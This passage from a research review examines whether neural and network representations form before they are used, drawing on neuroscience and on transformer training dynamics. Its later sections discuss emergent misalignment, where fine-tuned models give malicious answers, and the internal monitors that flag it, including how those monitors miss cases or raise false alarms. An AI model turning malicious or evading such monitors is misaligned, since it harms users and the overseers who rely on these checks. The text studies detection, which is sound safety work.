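where *μ* is the neuron's average response in a corridor and *σ* is its standard deviation. They called a neuron selective if this score was at least 0.3 in either direction. That is a low bar for one cell. If the responses were normally distributed, an observer watching a neuron with a score of 0.3 could name the corridor only about 56% of the time, so any reliable information has to come from many such cells together.

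In the medial visual areas, beside the primary visual cortex, the number of selective neurons rose by a similar amount in the rewarded and unrewarded mice. It did not rise in the mice that saw gratings, so time spent running in virtual reality was not the cause. Neurons in the unrewarded mice even came to distinguish two different pictures of leaves. Neither picture had been paired with a reward, so the neurons must have been responding to how the walls looked. Neurons further forward, in the anterior visual areas, developed a signal that built up before the water came and stopped when it arrived, but only in the rewarded mice.

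Zhong and colleagues predicted that the changes in unrewarded mice would help them later, and tested this in 23 new animals. Eleven spent ten days in the textured corridors without reward, seven spent ten days in corridors with gratings, and five had no such experience. All then had five days of training in which only one of two textured corridors contained water. The mice that already knew the textures began to distinguish the corridors on the first day they had to lick for water, while the others did not. By the end of the week, all three groups did well. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024) reports that mice also learned to categorise sounds faster if they had heard them passively, whether before the training or between sessions.

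This looks very much like a state that forms before the animal has a use for it and then speeds up learning. But the mice whose learning improved were not the mice whose brains the researchers imaged, and nobody silenced the medial areas to see whether the advantage disappeared, so exposure may have helped through changes somewhere else. The unrewarded mice may also have already been using the new activity, for instance to recognise a familiar corridor, which would not have shown up in their licking. In that case the activity served memory before it served the task, and Baker and colleagues would count that as a causal role.

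### Hippocampal preplay

A more surprising claim is that the brain contains activity matching an experience the animal hasn't had yet. When a mouse rests after a run, its hippocampal place cells often fire in a rapid burst that repeats the order in which they fired on the track. Researchers call this replay. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, reported that such an order could also appear before the run, and called this preplay. They looked for it as follows:

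1. They recorded from mice resting on a familiar track, while a barrier kept them out of a new arm.
2. They removed the barrier and noted the order in which place cells fired as the mice explored the arm.
3. They went back to the recordings from the rest period and found every burst that included at least four of those cells.
4. They compared the firing order in each burst with the order on the new arm, and counted a match if the correlation was stronger than 97.5% of those they obtained after shuffling the order of the cells.

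About 14% of the bursts matched, compared with 3% expected by chance. Of the 75 matching bursts, 54 had no significant correlation with the familiar track, so most were not simply replays of it. The researchers also recorded bursts in four mice resting in a box before they had ever been on a straight track. Of these bursts, 16% matched the order in which the cells later fired on the mice's first track.

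The bursts may not be statistically independent. The 75 matches came from roughly 530 bursts, but these were recorded in only three mice running in two directions, which gives six firing orders to compare them with. If a mouse's cells tend to fire in one particular order at rest, many of its bursts will be alike. If that order happened to resemble the order on the new arm, this single coincidence would produce dozens of matches. Dragoi and Tonegawa calculated significance with a binomial test, which treats every burst as independent, so the probability they report, below 10<sup>−32</sup>, overstates the strength of the evidence. It is more reassuring that they found the effect in all four of the inexperienced mice.

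The result also depends on what one means by chance. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, reanalysed recordings from four rats that slept before and after running on a track. They measured how long the position decoded from each burst kept moving along the track, and compared the real bursts with three kinds of scrambled data:

| What they scrambled | Sleep before the run | Sleep after the run |
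|---|---|---|
| The order of moments within a burst | More sequences than chance | More sequences than chance |
| Which neuron fired which spikes | No more than chance | More sequences than chance |
| Where on the track each neuron's preferred place lies | No more than chance | More sequences than chance |

Scrambling the moments is the most lenient of these controls because it also disrupts the smooth rise and fall of each neuron's firing, which makes the real data look more orderly by comparison. Even by this standard, long sequences were rare before the run. The excess of bursts with more than 100 milliseconds of steady movement was 0.64% in sleep before the run, 4.21% in sleep afterwards and 16.07% during waking rest.

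Wu and Wei suggest that different choices of control may explain why some groups found preplay and others didn't. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dragoi and Tonegawa shuffled the order of the cells, which resembles the second row of the table more than the first. Dragoi and Tonegawa attributed earlier failures to find preplay to small samples and to methods that compared cells only in pairs. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) provides more recent support for preplay. When the animals in that study met a new detour, their place cells quickly fired in sequences that matched fragments of preplay from the sleep before. These sequences appeared several laps before any replay of the detour, so replay is unlikely to have produced them.

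Even if preplay is real, it probably isn't about the future track. A mouse in a closed box has no access to a track it has never seen, so nothing in its brain can depend on which track the experimenter is about to bring out. The hippocampus already has groups of cells that tend to fire in order, and it probably assigns one of these orders to a new place when the mouse gets there. If so, the burst carries information about how the brain will encode the track, but not about the track itself. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) supports this reading with simulated networks of randomly clustered neurons. Their connections didn't describe any particular environment, yet the networks also produced preplay that was significant when the researchers compared it with scrambled moments.

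Calling the burst "preplay of the new arm" therefore describes it by what it later became, which carries the same risk of hindsight as labelling an early network feature by what it develops into. Wu and Wei point out that rats may have known similar places, so some of the sequences could instead be replays of those. *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* (2019) reports a similar effect in 21 people. Before they saw a new set of objects, their brain activity ran through the positions that the objects would occupy in a sequence. They had learned the positions earlier, so the study calls this "transfer replay" rather than preplay.

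The case is different when an animal can see where it might go. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), rats could see food in an arm of a maze that they had not yet visited. While they rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched their later runs in that arm, and the rats afterwards preferred it. The rats could get information about the arm by sight, and the sequences may already have been used for planning. However, sequences leading away from the food were about as common as sequences leading to it, which is harder to explain as planning a way to reach it.

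### Patterns that a decoder can read and the brain may not

In all these experiments, the researcher's decoder might be picking up information that the rest of the brain does not use. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, proposed a way to check this without intervening. If people rely on a pattern to recognise what they are looking at, the pattern should be weaker on trials where they get the answer wrong. They scanned people during a visual task and found information about an object's category in two parts of the cortex. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, but not in the retinotopic cortex, whose layout follows the image on the retina.

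They conclude that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that a classifier can find. This is probably right, but visual recognition still depends on retinotopic cortex, because most of the information that later areas receive about the image comes through it. The brain may not read the coarse pattern across the scanner's measurements, each of which averages over many thousands of neurons. The positive result is also inconclusive, because a moment of inattention could both weaken the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and cause a mistake, without the pattern influencing the answer.

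Zhong and colleagues could make a similar comparison because their mice licked on some trials with a new picture of leaves and not on others. Activity in the anterior areas differed between these trials, but activity in the medial areas, where exposure had changed the most neurons, did not. The mice may have used the medial activity to identify the corridor but not to decide whether to lick, or they may not have used it at all.

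A brain-computer interface removes some of this uncertainty, because the experimenters know its readout exactly. Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used one to test which patterns monkeys could readily use. The monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of about 90 recorded units in motor cortex. This activity stayed mostly within about ten dimensions. The researchers then changed the rule that turned activity into movement. The monkeys could succeed under some of the new rules by producing familiar patterns at different times, while other rules required combinations of activity outside the usual ten dimensions.

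For example, the activity of two neurons might always rise and fall together. If a joint rise used to move the cursor right and now moves it left, the monkey only needs to use an old pattern for a new purpose. If the cursor now depends on the difference between the two neurons' activity, the monkey has to produce a pattern that doesn't normally occur. Within a few hours, the monkeys learned rules of the first type much better than those of the second. *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (Oby et al., 2019) later found that monkeys could learn the harder rules too, given several days of practice.

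Both types of rule were linear, so a linear format alone does not make activity easy to use; it also matters whether the activity already occurs. But the familiar patterns were probably already in use before the experiment, because motor cortex uses them to move the arm. The monkeys learned a new use for these patterns, so the result is weaker support for unused content than it might seem.

Researchers can now decode a good deal from the brains of very young infants but have few ways to find out what the infants can do. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age* (2026), O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, birds and trees. Patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex already distinguished the categories. The infants only looked at the pictures, so the scans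 do not show whether they treated two cats as more alike than a cat and a bird.

The infants may well have used this information in ways that nobody scored. Infants look longer at things that seem new, so a two-month-old who has grown bored of cats might look longer at a bird. The information could also have helped them remember what they had seen, or learn categories that they would use months later. Or the decoder may have relied on differences in shape and texture that happen to separate cats from trees, in which case the activity need not have represented categories. Measuring how long the same infants look at new members of each category would help to choose between these explanations, though an infant who can tell birds from cats might still show no preference.

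## What is gained by studying states during training

Following a network through training costs far more than examining it once at the end. Researchers must save many checkpoints, repeat each measurement on all of them, and interpret states that may never lead to anything. The case for doing so comes down to four claims:

1. Early states help to explain how a network acquired a capability.
2. They are the material that later learning recruits.
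3. They can forecast a capability before it appears.
4. They can warn of an unwanted change before the outputs show it.

### Explaining how a capability formed

A finished network may reveal which parts it relies on, but not the order in which they formed or what they did before.

If a text mentions "Anna Kowalska", a language model will usually predict "Kowalska" when "Anna" appears again. This ability is called induction, and it takes two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer adds a record of the previous word to each word's hidden state. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a word whose record matches the current word, and copies that word. At the second "Anna", it attends to "Kowalska", whose record is "Anna".

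Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for the previous-token head and the induction head in Pythia's public checkpoints. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token attention score was 0.37, about ten times its baseline. The induction score was still 0.019, and repetition in the text hardly improved the model's predictions. At the next stage, the induction score reached 0.93. In two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head also appeared before the ability to copy.

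Howe trained small networks on artificial languages to find out why the first head forms. The head did not form in ten networks whose training text never repeated itself. The other networks therefore developed it because their text contained repetition, even though they could not yet copy well. Copying improved slightly before it jumped, so the head was probably already lowering the loss a little. In a second language, the previous word also helped to predict the next one directly, and the head formed even in ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. The same head can thus form for two different reasons, and finding it in a finished network does not show which one applied. On a teleosemantic account, that history could affect what the head's output represents.

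This approach works only if researchers know which heads to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that needs no such knowledge, the local learning coefficient. Take all the settings of the weights near a minimum of the loss that raise the loss by no more than *ε*, and let *V(ε)* be the volume they fill. As *ε* shrinks,

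*V(ε) ≈ c ε*<sup>λ</sup> *(log(1/ε))*<sup>m−1</sup>,

where *c* and *m* are constants and *λ* is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights. If the loss is *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, the region is a disc of area *πε*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss is only *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, the second weight can vary freely, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, so *λ* = 1/2. Doubling *λ* therefore gives a rough count of the weights that matter. A lower coefficient means that there are more ways to change the weights without making the predictions worse.

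Nobody can calculate this volume for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near their current values *w\**, with a pull towards low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average:

*λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ*<sub>n</sub>*(w)] − ℓ*<sub>n</sub>*(w\*))*.

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *β* sets the strength of the pull. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, which a network in training has not reached, but the estimates were stable in practice.

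They applied this to a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training at the points where the curve levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), the coefficient rose by 22.5 in the second stage, fell by 1.6 in the third and rose by 8.6 in the fourth. The loss fell in all three, so the change from one stage to the next shows in the direction of the coefficient but not in that of the loss. The coefficient does not identify what formed, so the researchers had to measure the heads directly to find out.

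These curves show only the order of events, so they are weaker evidence for an explanation than Chen and colleagues' experiment, which suppressed syntactic attention during training.

### Material for later learning

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest support for the second claim in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading. In the grid version, a linear probe could still decode the agent's current subgoal from the hidden states, with increasing accuracy as the agent moved.

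The researchers then trained a matrix *U*<sup>(g)</sup> for each subgoal *g*, which changes the hidden state *e* in the middle of the network:

*e ← e + U*<sup>(g)</sup>*e*.

Switching these controllers on in the right order made the model complete longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that did not appear in training. Another network learned, without labels, to generate such controllers and to switch between them when the subgoal changed.

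In the last step, the model had to learn new tasks from a single reward for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's outputs, failed because random attempts succeeded only about once in a million. Reinforcement learning that chose among the internal controllers reached a high success rate, but the rate stayed close to zero when the researchers trained the model and the controller network together instead of pretraining the model first.

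The subgoal information probably already had a use in pretraining, before reinforcement learning gave it another, because knowing where an agent is heading helps to predict its next step. Ordinary reinforcement learning also started from a pretrained model, but it failed, so later learning cannot always use information that is decodable. The comparison with joint training is indirect because joint training differs in two ways: it has no separate pretraining phase, and it lets the model's weights change. A more direct test would remove only the subgoal information from the pretrained model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

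Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can give an existing state an effect that it lacked. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model that reasons in writing breaks off with a word like "Wait" and tries another approach. They gave the same written reasoning to the base model Llama-3.1-8B and to a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They averaged the base model's hidden states from shortly before backtracking steps and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting direction to the reasoning model's hidden states made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's did not have this effect.

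The direction in the base model is close to an unused state, at least for backtracking, though the base model may have used it for something else. It was active across much of the text and did not predict backtracking well. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof from one pair of models.

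### Billa's study of RankMe

Forecasting a capability is harder than tracing which earlier states it recruited, because the researcher has to recognise those states before knowing what capability they will contribute to. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested whether a simple geometric measure can identify them in advance.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and network. Billa counted a task as acquired at a given level once the network's accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints, which happened in 142 of the 144 cases.

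The measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. For each task, Billa collected the last layer's hidden states on 200 examples into a matrix and computed its singular values *σ*<sub>i</sub>, which describe how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

*p*<sub>i</sub> *= σ*<sub>i</sub> */ Σ*<sub>j</sub> *σ*<sub>j</sub> and *RankMe = exp(−Σ*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> *log p*<sub>i</sub>*)*.

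Three equal singular values give a RankMe of 3. If one of the three accounts for 90% of the total and the others for 5% each, RankMe is about 1.5.

RankMe collapsed for every task in every network during the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 in networks of all sizes, which would fit numbers arranged on a circle. Billa called the lowest point a precursor if it came before the network acquired the task. At the middle level of difficulty, it did so for each of the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) in all six networks, and this held across three random seeds. The networks often acquired the easy tasks during the collapse, so there was no gap between collapse and acquisition.

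Billa then tested Pythia and found no gap on seven standard benchmarks, but found one on a logical deduction task. On that task's prompts, RankMe in Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps.

### Why the collapse is not yet a forecast

Anything that happens in the first thousand steps of training comes before everything that a network learns later. In Billa's networks, the initial increase in the learning rate ended at step 1,000, and the earliest that any network learned a hard task at the middle level was step 2,600. That order does not make the learning-rate schedule a precursor of multiplication.

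The collapse also does not show when the network will acquire a particular ability. In the network with 1.8 million parameters, the collapse ended by about step 1,000, but the ability to do two-digit addition appeared at step 3,100 and two-digit multiplication at step 54,000. RankMe measured early in training separates hard tasks from easy ones, but it predicts the order in which tasks of the same class are learned no better than chance. The figure of 49,000 steps is similarly imprecise. It seems to be the interval between the recovery at step 1,000 and the checkpoint at step 50,000, where the model was right only 24% of the time.

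Billa accepts that RankMe does not predict the order but thinks it indicates whether a capability is coming. Two cases count against this. RankMe for multiplication collapsed in the smallest network, which never learned the hardest version. It also collapsed and recovered on the logical deduction prompts in Pythia-410M, where accuracy peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%.

The perfect record also depends on some choices. Another of Billa's tables gives 89% for the networks with 25 and 85 million parameters, perhaps because it includes the easier versions of the hard tasks. If one dates acquisition to the halfway point in the log-probability of the correct answer, the rate in the 85-million-parameter network drops to 22%. Billa replies that accuracy at that point is at most 15%, so the network cannot yet do the task. That is a fair reply about capability, but the outputs had still begun to change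 before the supposed precursor appeared.

Billa's probes are more relevant to unused information than RankMe is. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, they could extract the correct next token from hidden states far more often than the network gave a correct answer. However, the probe's score is per token, while the network had to get the whole answer right. The table shows how often whole answers would be right in the 85-million-parameter network if each token were right as often as the probe, independently of the others:

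| Task, middle level | Probe, per token | Implied whole answers | Network's whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 96% | 82% | 26% |
| Reversing five digits | 77% | 27% | 0% |
| Modular arithmetic, one-digit answers | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Addition, three-digit answers | 84% | 59% | 48% |
| Multiplication, three-digit answers | 77% | 46% | 47% |

The gap disappears for multiplication and shrinks for addition, but remains large for copying and modular arithmetic. Scoring the network's own output token by token would show how much of the gap is real.

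### Why the local learning coefficient gave no precursor

Billa also measured the local learning coefficient in the smallest network and found no discrete event before acquisition. The coefficient peaked at around step 400 and then declined continuously. Whether that peak counts as an event depends partly on the definition, since it comes before the network learns any of the hard tasks, just as the lowest point of RankMe does. Billa also describes the coefficient as rising along with accuracy on modular arithmetic, which is difficult to reconcile with a continuous decline.

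There is a better reason not to expect a forecast from it. The coefficient describes the loss around the network's current weights, so it should change when the network moves to a different kind of solution, and its behaviour often changes then as well. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate two questions that are easy to run together. For solutions that fit *n* examples with loss *L*, the theory behind the coefficient compares

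*nL + λ log n*,

and favours the solution with the lower total. When two solutions fit equally well, it favours the one with the smaller *λ*. That determines which solution is statistically preferable, but not when training will reach it. In their experiments on grokking, the coefficient tracked the start of generalisation.

### A forecast that could have failed

Howe's study of induction comes closer to a real forecast. Thirty networks that differed only in their random seed learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe recorded when each network's previous-token score first passed 0.10. Networks that passed this mark earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but a lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. A high correlation alone therefore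 doesn't show that a measure gives advance notice.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new networks. Its predicted 300-step intervals contained the step at which the ability to copy appeared in all ten wider networks and in nine of ten networks trained on a different language. Changing the learning rate or batch size changed the number of steps between the alarm and the ability to copy, but across 80 runs the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm.

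The networks that could not learn to copy provided the most informative test. None of them set off the alarm in the simple language, but all ten did in the language that gave the previous-token head another use. Requiring a small improvement in copying as well as the head removed these false alarms, but the alarm then depended on a change in behaviour and was no longer purely internal. Howe's results also concern one capability in small networks, and researchers already knew which head to watch.

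Earlier training runs may be a better guide where no such knowledge exists. *What Will Post-Training Fix* (2026) compared ways of predicting which problems a base model would improve on with further training. Gains in a separate run from the same base model predicted these improvements better than any signal measured in the base model.

### Warnings during fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with the top 1,000. The most effective feature responds in ordinary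 text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

Researchers at OpenAI also fine-tuned separate models on datasets of 6,000 examples, each with a different share of bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score was above zero with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI suggested that such findings could lead to an early warning system for use during training.

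But the 5% is a share of the data, and each measurement comes from a different model at the end of fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it changes earlier in training. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If none of 1,000 answers is malicious, the true rate could still be around 0.3%.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did follow models through time. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction *d*<sub>t</sub> in the hidden states for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they measured how far the average hidden state *h̄* had moved along each direction:

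*Δs*<sub>t</sub> *= (h̄*<sup>(k)</sup> *− h̄*<sup>(0)</sup>*) · d*<sub>t</sub>.

A model trained on other fine-tuning runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. It was tested on 468 checkpoints from new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47%.

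The alarm worked much less well as an advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to run a full behavioural test, since it takes little compute.

A warning of misalignment would be useful if it came early enough. In fine-tuning on insecure code, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had on average completed 93% of their task learning before misalignment appeared. But the study found suitable stopping points by testing behaviour every five steps, without using any internal signal. Internal signals also may not be dependable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the ones it examined were inconsistent and did not reliably coincide with the start of misalignment, which itself depended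 on details of the data such as response length.

### False alarms, hindsight and unknown contents

Even with low error rates, most alarms can be false if misalignment is rare. Nearly half of the checkpoints that Nghiem and colleagues tested were misaligned, so almost all the alarms were correct. If only one checkpoint in 100 were misaligned, the same error rates would make about two in three alarms false. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) found that lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Lead times, such as the 600 to 1,600 steps that *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports, should therefore be given with a false-alarm rate.

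Monitors can also fail when conditions change. Nghiem and colleagues' best monitor missed every misaligned checkpoint of a larger Qwen model until they refitted it on that model's own data. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes moved the hidden states nearly three-quarters as far as harmful fine-tuning did, so the size of the change alone is not enough to identify harmful fine-tuning.

Researchers use hindsight when they choose what to monitor. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they repeated the ranking without the test questions that reveal misalignment, the feature came in the top 100, but they were still comparing models before and after training on data they knew to be bad. Ranking features by how much their activity rises also misses those whose activity falls. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features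 suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature whose activity fell most was the most effective at making misaligned models behave well again. A probe can also mislead if it isn't tested on new runs. Howe describes one that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but new runs showed that it was mainly detecting the researcher's own changes to training.

Searching for contents that nobody has thought of is the hardest problem. A probe needs labels, so someone must first guess the content. RankMe and the local learning coefficient can be computed without a guess, but a change in either doesn't identify the content. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidates, though Wang and colleagues needed a test for the unwanted behaviour to find out which of their 1,000 candidates mattered. This is harder for an unused state, because steering with it may have no effect yet.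 The computation required also grows with the number of checkpoints. Linear probing took about 146 of the 231 GPU-hours in Billa's study, where the researcher knew all eight tasks in advance and the largest network probed had 85 million parameters.

### What a report of an unused representation should state

- **State:** the network, checkpoint, layer and position, and the number of training runs in which the state appeared.
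- **Content:** what the state is supposed to be about, what fixes that content, and which rival contents the test inputs rule out.
- **Sense of "represents":** whether the claim is that the state carries information, holds it in a usable format, or has a function.
- **Decoding:** the kind of probe, its score on the untrained network and on shuffled labels, and a score for the network's own output on the same scale.
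- **Lack of influence:** the intervention, the outputs it covered, the smallest effect it could have detected, and whether it worked at a later checkpoint.
- **Timing:** when the information became decodable and when it began to affect behaviour, with the spacing of the checkpoints.
- **Selection:** how many states and features the researchers searched, and whether they chose this one before looking at later checkpoints.
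- **Forecasts and warnings:** the lead time, together with the false-alarm rate in runs where the capability or behaviour never appeared.
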